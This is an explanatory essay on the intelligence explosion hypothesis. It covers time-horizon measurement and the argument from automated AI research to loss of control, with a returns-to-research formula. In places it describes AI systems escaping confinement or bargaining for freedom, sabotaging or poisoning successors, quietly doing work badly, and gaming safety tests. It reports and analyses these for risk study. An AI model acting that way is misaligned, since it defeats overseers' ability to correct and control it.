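# The intelligence explosion hypothesis and task length as a measure of how close it is

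## What the hypothesis says and why people look for a proxy

According to the intelligence explosion hypothesis, AI systems that can do AI research would build better AI systems, which would be better at AI research too and would build better ones still. If each round brought large enough gains quickly enough, years of progress would fit into months or less, and people might lose control of the result.

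The mathematician I. J. Good described such an "intelligence explosion" in 1965, and for decades it was mainly theorists who discussed it. Now the companies that build the most capable systems discuss it as a practical prospect. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), who include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and a co-founder of Anthropic, judge the evidence preliminary and sometimes mixed, but consistent with an explosion, in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* OpenAI hopes to have an "automated AI researcher" by March 2028, according to its *Research acceleration* (2026). Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*, reported that Pachocki warned of the risks and said he hoped for a slowdown in the same week that the company published that goal.

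Recursive self-improvement, the phrase in Kahn's title, means AI systems building better AI systems, which in turn build better ones. The dispute is about where this process leads, and an explosion is only one possibility. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls the process recursive self-improvement even when humans still do almost all of the work or the gains quickly fade. By that definition, it has already begun in a small way. Researchers used AI to find better training methods in 2016 and a faster way to multiply matrices, the core arithmetic of AI, in 2022.

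### How a company makes a frontier model

A model is a large mathematical function, stored as billions of adjustable numbers, that takes in text or images and produces text or other output. A frontier model is one of the most capable at a given time. Developers train a model by using software that automatically and repeatedly adjusts its numbers until its output improves. Training takes compute, or computing power, which developers also use to run experiments and operate models. Compute comes from data centers full of specialized chips.

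An agent is a model together with software that gives it tools and lets it act repeatedly. A model on its own can suggest code, but an agent can also write the code to a file, run it, read the error message and try again.

AI research here means all the work that goes into making the next model better than the last. It starts with an idea, such as a change to the model's internal design or a new way to filter the training data. Researchers turn the idea into code, try it on small models and extrapolate to full size, because a full training run is far too expensive for testing a hunch. But small experiments may be a poor guide to what works at the largest scale.

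Ideas that survive go into the main training run, in which the model learns from an enormous body of text, largely by predicting what comes next. Chan and colleagues note that such a run can take three months or more. The developer then trains the model further, for instance by having it attempt problems in mathematics or programming. Software checks the answers, and training reinforces whatever led to the correct ones. Finally, the developer tests what the model can do and whether it is safe to release. The company's researchers typically use a new model before the public does.

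By late 2026, agents help with nearly all of this, though very unevenly. Coding is the most automated part. AI systems write most of the code inside the companies that build them (more than 80% of approved code at Anthropic by May), and some research staff delegate all of their coding. Agents also run experiments. OpenAI compares its own agents to a research intern and says that, with a clearly specified job and a person to direct them, they can finish some work that would take an experienced researcher days.

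AI agents' results are uneven even within engineering. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference, which means running a finished model. OpenAI's 2026 model GPT-6 also fails some debugging problems from the company's research that experienced people can solve in hours or days.

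Humans still do most of the choosing. At OpenAI, people set the research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. AI systems show some ability to make such judgments. Chan and colleagues cite work in which AI systems were sometimes better than human experts at predicting which research ideas would succeed. They also describe an automated pipeline that came up with ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a conference workshop, where standards can be lower than at the main conference.

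But when METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, asked models to design new evaluations of AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The more research consists of such design choices, the more this weakness matters, because a badly chosen experiment is of little use even if an agent can code it quickly.

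### Better software and better hardware

A developer can improve its models by using more compute or by using compute more efficiently. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) treats a model's capability as the product of its training compute and the efficiency of the training methods. If a developer doubles its training compute and also finds methods three times as efficient, the new model is about as capable as one trained by the old methods with six times the original compute.

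Growth in that efficiency is called algorithmic progress. Chan and colleagues use an estimate that software improvements alone double training efficiency roughly every four and a half months. At that rate, a capability level that takes 100 units of compute to reach today would take 50 units in four and a half months and about 16 in a year.

AI could speed up either factor. On the hardware route, it would help design better chips and make more of them. It already helps with chip design. On the software route, it would improve algorithms, data, code and the way a company organizes its research.

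Each turn of the hardware loop typically takes years, because a better chip design has to be manufactured and the chips then need data centers to house them. But a better AI system can start work on its successor almost immediately, using chips the company already has. Much of the recent discussion is therefore about a software-driven intelligence explosion, which would come from better algorithms, data and code alone while the stock of chips stays roughly the same.

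"Almost immediately" needs some qualification. If the improvement requires a new main training run, it can take three months, although a developer can also keep improving an existing model through further training. Algorithmic progress also depends on compute as well as labor, because researchers need compute to test their ideas. A company whose staff do five times as much work should not expect its models to improve five times as fast.

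### Why people want a proxy

Nobody has observed an intelligence explosion. Other technologies have fed back into their own development (faster chips run the software engineers use to design the next chips), but people still did much of the research. Chan and colleagues think AI may differ in how much of that human work it could take over. There is therefore no earlier case to show what the first months look like or which quantity changes first. Chan and colleagues want governments to be able to detect the onset of an explosion, but they acknowledge that a precise working definition is still a task for future research.

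The natural approach would be to measure the research directly, by tracking what share of it AI does, how quickly methods improve, and how a company divides its compute between experiments and agents. Much of that information is available only inside AI companies, which use their newest systems internally first and could automate much of their research without outsiders noticing. Mandatory reporting rules either don't adequately cover this internal use or don't specify which figures to report. Some companies publish figures voluntarily, but these are incomplete and uneven.

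METR's 2026 investigation of Anthropic is about as close as an outsider has come to assessing AI R&D acceleration inside a developer. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could accelerate other developers. The public learned the main conclusion, that capabilities at Anthropic were improving about twice as fast as before, but could not examine most of the reasons for it. Full publication might not have settled the question, since METR found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

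People therefore look for a proxy, something they can measure in place of something they cannot measure directly. Ideally, an outsider could measure it on models that anyone can use, and repeat the measurement in the same way for years. Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with a rule for scoring the answers, come close to that, and AI developers have long relied on them. However, the scores are hard to interpret. If a model goes from 60% to 80%, it has become better at that test, but nobody can tell from the score how much closer it has come to running a research project.

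Task length keeps the fixed set of problems but changes the unit to human working time. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Wijk, Ziegler and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on a set of tasks and estimated the task length at which an AI agent's chance of success falls to 50%. That length is the agent's time horizon. One task, speeding up a Python program by moving its calculations onto a graphics processor, takes a specialist about eight hours. An agent with an even chance at tasks of that size has a time horizon of eight hours, even if it finishes in twenty minutes, because the hours measure the difficulty of the task, not the agent's running time. The best models of early 2025 had a time horizon of a little under two hours. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) reports that the figure was about one human working week by November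 2026. People plan research projects in weeks and months, so the time horizon can seem to show how far AI still has to go before it can complete one.

### What there is to judge

Whether that reading is fair depends on what one wants to know, and the hypothesis contains several claims, some of which could be true without the others. For example, Davidson (2026) wrote in *Updates from METR report* that METR's findings on Anthropic had moved him strongly toward the view that AI would soon fully automate AI research. They moved him only moderately toward the view that progress would then accelerate until it reached superintelligence, meaning an AI system far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. He wrote that an explosion was still "far from inevitable".

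To judge how close an intelligence explosion is, one first has to ask whether AI can do nearly all of the research, including deciding what to try next. Task length bears more directly on this question than on any other, because coding, debugging and machine learning make up much of the work in an AI company and most of the test. But METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the test tasks are self-contained and well-specified, with success criteria that software can check. A time horizon of a week is good evidence about how well AI can do work of that sort, but much weaker evidence about how well it can choose a research direction or design an evaluation.

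Even if AI can do AI research, progress might not accelerate. A larger and more capable automated workforce would speed up research, but new ideas get harder to find and experiments compete for compute. An agent's success rate on a set of software tasks does not show which effect is stronger. Faster growth in time horizons might be a sign that AI was accelerating its own development, but a surge of spending on chips could produce the same curve.

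Loss of control is a state in which humans can no longer correct, restrain or shut down AI systems that act against human interests. It could happen without an intelligence explosion, but Chan and colleagues argue that automated research would make it more likely, because people who take less part in the work have fewer opportunities to find problems and may lose the expertise to fix them. Whether humans would lose control depends on what the systems would do when nobody is checking, and on whether their developers could tell. Task length is only slightly relevant. An agent with a longer time horizon can do more before a person checks its work, so misplaced trust could do more harm, but the length of its time horizon doesn't show whether the trust is misplaced.

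## Setting out the argument from self-improvement to loss of control

The argument that automated AI research could end in loss of control has five premises:

1. AI systems come to match human AI researchers.
2. They build successors that are better than they are at the same work.
3. The gains continue for long enough to reach superintelligence.
4. This happens faster than people can test and correct the systems.
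5. Some of the systems have aims that conflict with ours.

An intelligence explosion requires AI that can do AI research, successors that do it better, and gains that follow one another quickly. The same improvements spread over a century would not count. If AI made ten years' worth of advances in six months and then stalled short of superintelligence, that would still be an intelligence explosion.

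The step from an intelligence explosion to loss of control depends on the premises about speed and aims. A superintelligence that nobody had time to test might turn out to be benign, and a system with bad aims is less dangerous if people have years to find the fault. Someone can think an explosion is likely and still reject either premise. The step also depends on an unstated assumption that a system whose aims conflict with people's could get past whatever barriers they had put around it.

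Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, set out the argument in three sentences and mentioned control only in the second half of the third. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better ones, and an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. The first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

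Two of Good's main successors quote the passage without that proviso: the philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, kept it but complained that Good had not followed up the most disturbing consequences. Vinge thought such a machine would no more be a human tool than humans are the tools of rabbits.

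### Matching human researchers

Good's argument started from a machine that already beat every human at everything. The current version starts from AI that is as good as people at one job, AI research. An AI that could do that research but not run a hospital would satisfy the premise. This version is also narrower than the one in Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which Brundage (2015) judged more rigorous and comprehensive than earlier work. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* quotes a passage in which Bostrom says the deeper issues arise only with machines that have enough general intelligence to replace humans across the board.

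Chalmers gave two reasons to expect human-level AI. The brain is a machine, so people should eventually be able to emulate it. Evolution also produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to do it faster. Neither argument gives much indication of when human-level AI will arrive. Writers in this tradition have been poor at predicting dates. Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, guessed 1978, and in 1996 Yudkowsky predicted a singularity by 2021, an estimate he later dropped. Chalmers was more cautious, saying in 2010 that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades.

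Agents now do so much of the work inside AI companies that arguments from principle matter less. The current dispute is about whether agents can also take over deciding what to work on.

If they can, a company would gain many researchers at once, because it can run as many copies of a model as its compute allows. Chan and colleagues estimate the number for OpenAI, which has enough compute to generate about 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) a day. On a set of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, roughly a researcher's working day. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 20 million researchers, with a margin of error of a factor of ten in either direction.

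Frontier companies now employ thousands of people. The estimate assumes that expert-level systems would cost no more to run than today's, and a company that used all this compute for research would have none left for its customers. But even with a figure 99% lower, a company would have far more researchers than it does now. It is less clear how much those researchers could achieve, since they would duplicate each other's work and compete for compute to run experiments.

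### Building better successors

Chalmers argues that a human-level system would lead to a better one because people will probably build it by a method they can keep improving. Machine learning is such a method, since developers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. Reproduction also creates human-level intelligence, but parents have no way to improve the process until it yields geniuses. Brain emulation has a similar limit, because a more exact emulation is only a closer copy of the brain. Today's models come from machine learning, so later developments have supported this part of the argument.

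An explosion requires more than one improved system. Chalmers calls the crucial assumption a "proportionality thesis", which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each system can design one that is 10% more intelligent than itself, intelligence keeps growing. If each gain is only half the last (10%, then 5%, then 2.5%), intelligence levels off about 21% above where it started.

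Chalmers compares Alan Turing with an average person to make the thesis plausible. He suggests that the difference in their abilities was small on any absolute scale, but Turing designed a computer and the average person would have designed nothing of importance.

The AI researcher François Chollet would explain Turing differently. Crivello quotes Chollet's summary of his case against an intelligence explosion in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*. Chollet argues that general intelligence does not exist, because a brain works only as part of a system that includes a body, other people and a culture. He says the current bottleneck is the environment, not the brain, and that human intelligence is mostly stored in civilization, which has been improving itself for a long time. On this view, Turing's brain would not have produced a computer in the fourteenth century, and a more intelligent machine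 might not produce much in an unchanged environment.

Yudkowsky answered in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where he worked. By then he saw self-improvement as only one part of a broader question, how a system's power grows with more resources and further optimization. He pointed out that programs that play the board game Go had recently improved very fast without redesigning themselves.

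Go is a favorable example, since a program can practice against itself and every game has a clear result. AI research gives less clear feedback than Go but is much closer to it than most science is. Chan and colleagues note that agents can quickly test whether a change to an AI system helped, whereas in biology they might have to wait for slower and noisier results from the physical world. An AI researcher's environment consists largely of code, data and chips, and automated researchers would have access to all of it from the start. They would also begin with much of what civilization has written down, because models learn from it in training. Chollet's objection is therefore weaker against AI research than against intelligence in general, though it still applies wherever an experiment needs months or a great deal of compute.

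Good had noticed a different obstacle in 1962. A selfish machine might not want to design a much better one, because the better one would replace it. He proposed letting the machine improve itself instead, for example by becoming larger. Chalmers also thought that advanced systems might decline to build successors, and he considered motivational obstacles more likely to prevent an explosion than any technical limit. This creates a tension within the argument, because a system whose aims conflict with ours has reason to worry that its successor's aims will conflict with its own. But the worry would slow an explosion only if the system could refuse the work or quietly do it badly.

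### Keeping the gains going

Good wrote that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" happen, and Yudkowsky's paper tries to turn that claim into a question about returns. If an AI puts a certain amount of thinking into improving its own thinking, how much more thinking does it get back? He illustrates this with a nuclear reactor, where the reaction grows if each neutron leads to more than one new neutron on average and dies out if it leads to fewer. Bostrom expressed the same idea as a fraction, in which the rate of improvement in intelligence equals the effort and skill applied to improving it, divided by how hard it is to improve.

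Yudkowsky describes three outcomes. In an "intelligence fizzle", each further gain takes exponentially more computing power, and millions of copies of the mathematician John von Neumann would achieve only slightly more than one copy. In an "intelligence combustion", AI gradually raises the growth rate of the whole economy. In an "intelligence explosion", the first system with sustained returns improves itself far beyond everyone else before it needs any new chip factories.

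Yudkowsky's argument for the last of these starts from evolution. Major steps in the evolution of our ancestors' brains did not each take ten times as long as the one before, which suggests that intelligence doesn't get exponentially harder to improve. And all of human progress, from farming to computers, came from people who could not use what they gained to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons. An AI could do the equivalent. Yudkowsky calls his summary of the evolutionary evidence "incredibly oversimplified", and evolution is at best indirect evidence about engineering. The point about reinvestment is stronger, because it rests on something that AI systems could do and no earlier inventor could.

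The economist Robin Hanson has long defended something like a gradual alternative to an intelligence explosion. In late 2008, he and Yudkowsky debated online whether a generally intelligent AI could improve its own capabilities very quickly. In Yudkowsky's paraphrase, which he says Hanson had not confirmed, progress comes from many people and firms across the world building on one another's discoveries, and any single AI would add only a tiny fraction. The world economy might come to double in anything from a month to a year. That would be extremely fast, but the change would be gradual and widely shared, and people would have some chance to react.

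Hanson's objection is strong against a lone program that rewrites itself, but weaker against the scenario that Chan and colleagues describe, in which a company has an automated workforce thousands of times larger than its human one. Such a company might no longer depend much on discoveries made elsewhere. Its own discoveries could still leak, and rivals now follow the leaders closely, but Ord argues that any lag would matter more if progress accelerated. If progress ran ten times as fast, a rival still four months behind would be missing more than three years of progress at today's pace.

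The intelligence explosion hypothesis requires the general intelligence of artificial agents to grow at an accelerating rate for long enough to cause a break in human history. The philosopher David Thorstad thinks its proponents have offered far too little evidence for such a strong claim.

This criticism is largely fair when applied to the older literature. Chalmers claimed only a "prima facie" case, and Yudkowsky presented the size of the returns as an open problem. Chan and colleagues can now cite historical estimates of whether growth in research labor outpaces the rising difficulty of finding new ideas. The central estimates favor acceleration, though with wide uncertainty. These estimates are an improvement on analogies with evolution, but they are not yet the evidence Thorstad asked for.

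Even sustained gains in one ability might not lead to superintelligence, because other abilities might not improve with it. To make this clear, Chalmers restated the argument without the word "intelligence". He wrote that it requires only an ability that is useful for creating more of the same ability, and programming is a plausible candidate. He thought the capacity to do science was more likely to grow along with such an ability than the capacity to be happy. Chan and colleagues accept that AI might become superhuman in fields such as mathematics and cybersecurity long before it does so generally, which would give people more time.

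### Outpacing human correction

The reactor also shows why speed matters for control. In the first human-made chain reaction, in 1942, each neutron led to 1.0006 new ones on average. The neutron level doubled every two minutes, and the physicist Enrico Fermi let it climb for 28 minutes before shutting the reaction down. It climbed that slowly only because about 0.6% of the neutrons arrived late, from the breakdown of fission products. If the neutrons released immediately had multiplied by the same factor on their own, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second, as Yudkowsky notes, and nobody could have shut the reaction down by hand in time.

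Fermi had also calculated in advance where the threshold lay, which nobody can do for AI. The comparison shows that whether a process will sustain itself and whether people will be able to stop it are separate questions. It also shows that delays that frustrate engineers, such as a three-month training run, may be what keeps a process manageable. It doesn't prove anything about how fast AI will improve, and Yudkowsky says he intends no argument by analogy.

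Ord gives more specific reasons to fear speed. Automated research would probably accelerate the work that creates risks more than it would accelerate safety research, deliberation inside the company and society's efforts to understand what is happening, all of which reduce risks. Each new model would also be a larger jump from the last, so people would lose the chance to learn from the mistakes of moderately powerful systems before having to deal with very powerful ones.

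The argument depends on development speeding up more than testing and correction do. If testing and correction sped up as much, an explosion could be very fast without outpacing them.

### Aims that conflict with ours

For this argument, a system has an aim if it steers toward some result and works around what gets in the way. It need not have feelings or consciousness. Good pointed out in 1962 that even homing missiles behave as if they were motivated. Yudkowsky says his reactor comparison breaks down on this point, because a pile of uranium doesn't try to push out a control rod that an operator has put in.

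Philosophers disagree about whether a highly intelligent system would have aims that people could live with. Chalmers traced the disagreement to David Hume and Immanuel Kant. Hume held that reason does not determine what one values, so a system with any level of intelligence could value anything. Kant held that some values are more rational than others, and that a fully rational being would be moral. If Kant was right, and if intelligence brings rationality with it, an intelligence explosion might also bring a "morality explosion". Chalmers leaned toward Hume, as did Bostrom, who argued that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal.

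On Hume's view, good aims have to come from the way developers build the system. Chalmers saw that this would be harder with machine learning than with direct programming, because developers who train a system have only indirect influence over what it values. Aims can be dangerous without being malicious. Chalmers wrote that people could not expect to survive in the long run if a powerful system valued scientific progress and was indifferent to human existence. Bostrom compared people's position to that of gorillas, whose fate now depends more on humans than on the gorillas themselves.

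Hanson thinks we should ask AI systems to obey the law, which he argues matters more than sharing our values. People live alongside strangers with different values because everyone obeys the law. Chalmers replies that a system much more powerful than people would have little incentive to obey their laws, and that its own laws might protect people no better than ours protect ants. The reply is persuasive for one dominant superintelligence, but less so for Hanson's scenario, where many systems of similar power would have reason to keep one another in check.

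People might also confine a system until they trusted it. Vinge reports that the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler considered this feasible, but Vinge disagrees. He compares the system to a person locked in a house by captors who think a million times more slowly. Given years of their own time, he argues, the prisoner would surely find a way out. Chalmers adds that a perfectly sealed system would be pointless, because a system is useful only if it affects the outside world. Even a system that could only talk could offer to cure diseases in exchange for its freedom. He still recommends confinement for early systems because it is safer than nothing. According to Chan and colleagues, AI agents have already acted outside their intended bounds, so barriers can fail well before superintelligence.

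### Three risks in the 2026 version

Good attached one condition to his prediction. Chan and colleagues describe three risks, and they don't all depend on the same premises.

One risk is that capabilities would outgrow society's ability to adapt. An intelligence explosion would bring forward dangers such as biological attacks, cyberattacks and disruption of the labor market, and leave less time to prepare for them. In cybersecurity, defenders could use AI to work as fast as attackers. Defense is harder in biology. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture vaccines, distribute them and give them to patients one at a time. This risk requires rapid progress but not AI with aims of its own, since human attackers would be enough.

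Another is loss of oversight, to which the full five-premise argument applies. With fewer people checking the research, a misaligned system (one whose aims conflict with those of the people it is supposed to serve) could "poison" the development of its successors. Ord describes the extreme case of the same possibility, in which one such system might corrupt every system that came after it. The loop makes the problem worse because a fault that would have affected one product is passed on to all the later ones.

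The remaining risk is that checks on power erode. Governments, companies and branches of government can restrain one another only while none of them can vastly outthink the rest. A state might use an intelligence explosion to turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, and rivals who expected this might strike first. Within a country, automation could reduce the number of people whose cooperation a leader needs to seize power. This risk is greatest if the AI systems are obedient. Solving the problem of conflicting aims would remove much of the danger from lost oversight, but it would not stop a small group from using obedient systems against everyone else.

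### How a fast explosion might stay under control

Yudkowsky, who did as much as anyone to popularize fear of a sudden intelligence explosion, wrote that it would not necessarily be bad. He thought the outcome depended entirely on the AI's goals. If developers could get those right before the process began, a faster explosion would mostly bring the benefits sooner.

Chalmers suggested that developers who were less sure of themselves could take a more cautious route and design the first advanced systems to be strongly averse to creating successors. People would study each generation before deciding whether to allow the next. He called this "very far from foolproof", and it would work only if the aversion was real and lasted.

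Restraints on companies do not depend on the machine's motives in the same way. Ord mentions limits on how much capabilities may increase per month, compulsory pauses at set levels and rules that keep humans in meaningful control. Chan and colleagues suggest preparing ways to pause particular research workloads in data centers. Vinge would have expected all of these to fail, because he argued that each advance in automation brings such a great advantage that a ban only ensures that someone else gets there first. This is a serious problem for any restraint that one company or country adopts alone. Chan and colleagues respond to it by calling for tools that would let rivals verify each other's compliance. Such tools might make joint restraint possible, but they would have to exist before the explosion began.

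AI could also speed up safety research. Chan and colleagues cite a case in which AI systems, working autonomously, already found better solutions to a safety research problem than human experts had. If millions of automated workers can improve capabilities, some of them can look for ways to test and correct the systems. A company might even slow its capabilities research to let the safety work catch up.

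Whether that would be enough depends on how easy it is to check capability research and safety research. A capability gain usually shows up in a test. A safety method can pass a test because it fixed the problem or because the system learned to pass, and someone has to determine which. If the systems doing the safety research are themselves under suspicion, adding more of them doesn't settle the question. Chan and colleagues consider reliable oversight of AI by other AI an unsolved problem and note that recent generations of systems have become harder to oversee. The case for keeping control through automated safety work is therefore strongest early on, while people can still verify the results themselves.

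Constraints outside the data center might also cause delays. Even superhuman systems would have to wait for physical experiments, build supply chains for special materials and comply with regulations. These delays would limit what the systems could do with new capabilities, but would not necessarily slow the growth of those capabilities.

### What AI researchers think

AI researchers disagree about the argument. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 of them in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Seven worked at frontier AI companies and four had done so before. Nine were academics, and the other five came from other companies and nonprofits. Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes and covered whether AI would automate AI research, how companies would use such systems, and what risks and remedies the participants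 saw.

Twenty of the 25 participants named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly rejected the idea that AI systems could improve themselves recursively. But sixteen interviews included technical doubts about explosive growth, most often because of limits on compute. Fifteen participants distinguished between coming up with research ideas and carrying them out, and they often expected the first to be harder to automate. Two of them said that AI can generate any number of ideas and that the hard part is telling which ones are good.

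Most researchers at frontier companies saw a fairly clear path to automating AI research through steady improvement. Academics more often thought this would require a conceptual breakthrough, though one professor saw nothing to prevent AI from doing a PhD student's work.

Each camp had an explanation for the other's opinion. Skeptics said that companies have reason to exaggerate because they have to impress investors. Researchers with experience inside the companies said they had seen earlier objections fail firsthand, and one of them thought that academics avoided the subject for fear of losing funding. A PhD student said that raising it at a university risked ridicule. Both explanations could be true. The split may also partly reflect who chooses to work where, since people who already believe in rapid progress tend to leave universities for the companies.

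These numbers can't be generalized to AI researchers as a whole. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and those who accepted were probably more interested in the subject than those who didn't. Ten of the 25 participants came through personal recommendations and contacts, including contacts from an AI safety training program. A single author developed the categories for analyzing the transcripts, and an AI model sorted the participants' positions for the charts. The study is better evidence of why researchers disagree than of how many are on each side. It also predates a year in which AI companies automated much more of their work.

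In four of the interviews, researchers brought up task length as a measure of progress toward automated AI research. "If that's true, then you can put it on a calendar," one company researcher said of the trend, and guessed that a time horizon of 40 hours might be five doublings away. The best models reached about that length just over a year later. The same researcher also said that a model that was really good at coding would be "almost already very good" at AI research. A PhD student in the study disagreed and doubted that current language models could produce groundbreaking ideas, partly because nobody can reliably recognize such ideas in advance.

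## Testing whether the feedback loop would speed up or fade

If AI systems could do all the research at an AI company, including deciding what to try next, progress might keep accelerating, continue at a steady pace or slow down as the remaining problems got harder. Chalmers's proportionality thesis was an informal answer to the question of which would happen. Most recent work on the feedback loop starts from a formula that economists use for a similar question about ordinary research.

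### A formula for research

The economist Charles Jones published the original form of the formula in 1995 to explain how research makes whole economies more productive. Chan and colleagues apply this version to AI:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is software quality, which one can think of as how much a developer gets out of each unit of compute. The left side, dA/dt, is how fast A is rising. E is the amount of research labor.

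The exponent λ (lambda) describes how the speed of progress depends on the number of researchers working at once. At λ = 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed. At λ = 0.5, doubling them makes progress only 1.4 times as fast, because they duplicate each other's work or have to wait for one another.

The exponent β (beta) describes how much harder improvements get as the software gets better. At β = 0, a team of fixed size improves the software by the same percentage every month. At β = 1, that percentage halves each time the software doubles in quality.

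When β is above 0, a fixed team makes slower and slower progress in percentage terms. This is what usually happens. In computer hardware, agriculture and drug development, keeping up the same rate of progress has taken many more researchers over time.

For AI, Chan and colleagues use λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. With those values, labor has to grow by about 65% for every doubling of software quality to keep the pace constant.

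### Closing the loop

Companies have mostly gotten that extra labor by hiring. After full automation, it would come from the software. If A measures how efficiently models run, doubling A lets a company run twice as many automated researchers on the same chips. If A measures how efficiently models train, doubling it gives the company a more capable model but no extra copies. Chan and colleagues assume that this gain is worth as much as doubling the number of researchers, though they call the assumption potentially questionable.

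In both cases labor is proportional to software quality, so E = kA for some constant k. Each doubling of A then doubles the labor. A 65% increase would be enough to keep the doubling time constant, so each doubling is faster than the last.

The ratio of the two exponents, r = λ/β, determines the outcome and is called the returns to research effort. If r is above 1, progress accelerates for as long as r stays above 1. If r is exactly 1, software keeps improving at the same percentage rate. If r is below 1, progress fades, even though AI systems are still improving their successors. The values above give an r of about 1.39.

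The constant k, which reflects how many automated researchers a company could run at first, has no effect on r. Chan and colleagues estimated that OpenAI could run 20 million, based on token counts from benchmark runs, but a system that reasoned at greater length would need more tokens for a day's research. Even a very large error in this estimate would change only how far progress jumps when automation arrives, not whether it accelerates afterwards.

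The workforce could also grow quickly from that starting point. The price of running a model at a given level of ability has fallen 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the ability, partly because hardware got cheaper. If software alone achieved gains of that size, the number of automated researchers would grow 100-fold in eight months to just over two years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

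### A tenfold pace in 17 months

Under full automation, the percentage growth rate of software quality, A, is proportional to A^(λ−β), or A^0.39 in Chan and colleagues' example. Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so each doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before. After about eight and a half doublings, the growth rate is ten times its starting value.

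For the first doubling, Chan and colleagues take 4.5 months, the recent doubling time of training efficiency. They then add up nine doublings: 4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) / (1 − 0.76) comes to about 17 months. At that point, five weeks bring as much progress as a year does today. Some of the steps along the way are:

| Doubling | Months it takes | Months since full automation | Pace at the end (today = 1) |
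|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.3 |
| 3rd | 2.6 | 10.5 | 2.3 |
| 5th | 1.5 | 14.0 | 3.9 |
| 7th | 0.9 | 16.0 | 6.6 |
| 9th | 0.5 | 17.2 | 11.4 |

The acceleration would be easy to miss at first. The pace would take more than nine months to double, over half of the whole period, and would then rise fivefold in the remaining time.

The 17-month figure depends on more than r, because the speed of the acceleration depends on the difference between λ and β, and r is only their ratio. If both exponents were half as large (0.70 and 0.505), r would still be 1.39, but reaching a tenfold pace would take about 32 months instead of 17. The software would also have to become more than 100,000 times better to reach that pace, instead of about 370 times.

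The smaller exponents are arguably more realistic. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, as if each new researcher made the others more productive. Ord, like most people who use the formula, assumes λ is at most 1, because researchers who work at the same time get in each other's way.

The starting speed also matters. If training efficiency triples each year, as some estimates suggest, the first doubling would take 7.6 months and the pace would reach tenfold at 29 months. On the other hand, the example starts at today's pace, so it leaves out any jump from the arrival of millions of new researchers.

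### Where the estimates of r come from

Eth and Davidson made an early case for an r above 1 in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They compared how fast AI software improves with how fast the number of researchers grows. If software quality doubles more often than the research workforce does, each doubling of effort has produced more than one doubling of quality, and r is above 1.

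Efficiency improved much faster in some fields than in others. The compute needed to train an image recognition system to a fixed standard fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, so efficiency doubled every 16 months. For the game of Go, it doubled every four months. For language models, training efficiency doubled about every eight months, with a range of five to fourteen, and the cost of running a model of a given ability halved about every 3.6 months. Eth and Davidson gave most weight to language models and settled on a doubling time of six months for both training and running efficiency.

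Outside AI, almost half of the families of algorithms in one survey had barely improved in decades, at least on very large problems. The next approach to AI may therefore not improve as steadily as the current one.

With a six-month doubling time, r is above 1 if the research workforce takes longer than six months to double. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates that staff at frontier companies grew by a factor of two to three a year between 2023 and 2025. A workforce growing at that rate doubles every eight to twelve months, so r would be between about 1.3 and 2 if staff were the only input that mattered.

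The estimates that Chan and colleagues use come from Ho and Whitfill (2025), *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. They cover computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting the papers published in each field every year, and software quality by using existing estimates of how fast efficiency had improved. They then worked out which exponents, from a wide range of possible values, best fitted the two trends.

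The central estimates of r were between 1.2 and 1.9, with the highest for language models. The ranges with a 90% probability of containing the true value were very wide. For language models, the range was 1.07 to 3.21, so its low end was just above the threshold of 1. The other two ranges, 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, extend below 1, so the data for those fields are compatible with a loop that fades.

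Ho and Whitfill had only one average growth rate for software in each field. They concede that such data cannot determine the individual exponents, but hope that the ratio of the exponents is more reliable. This is a problem for the 17-month figure, which depends on the difference between the exponents.

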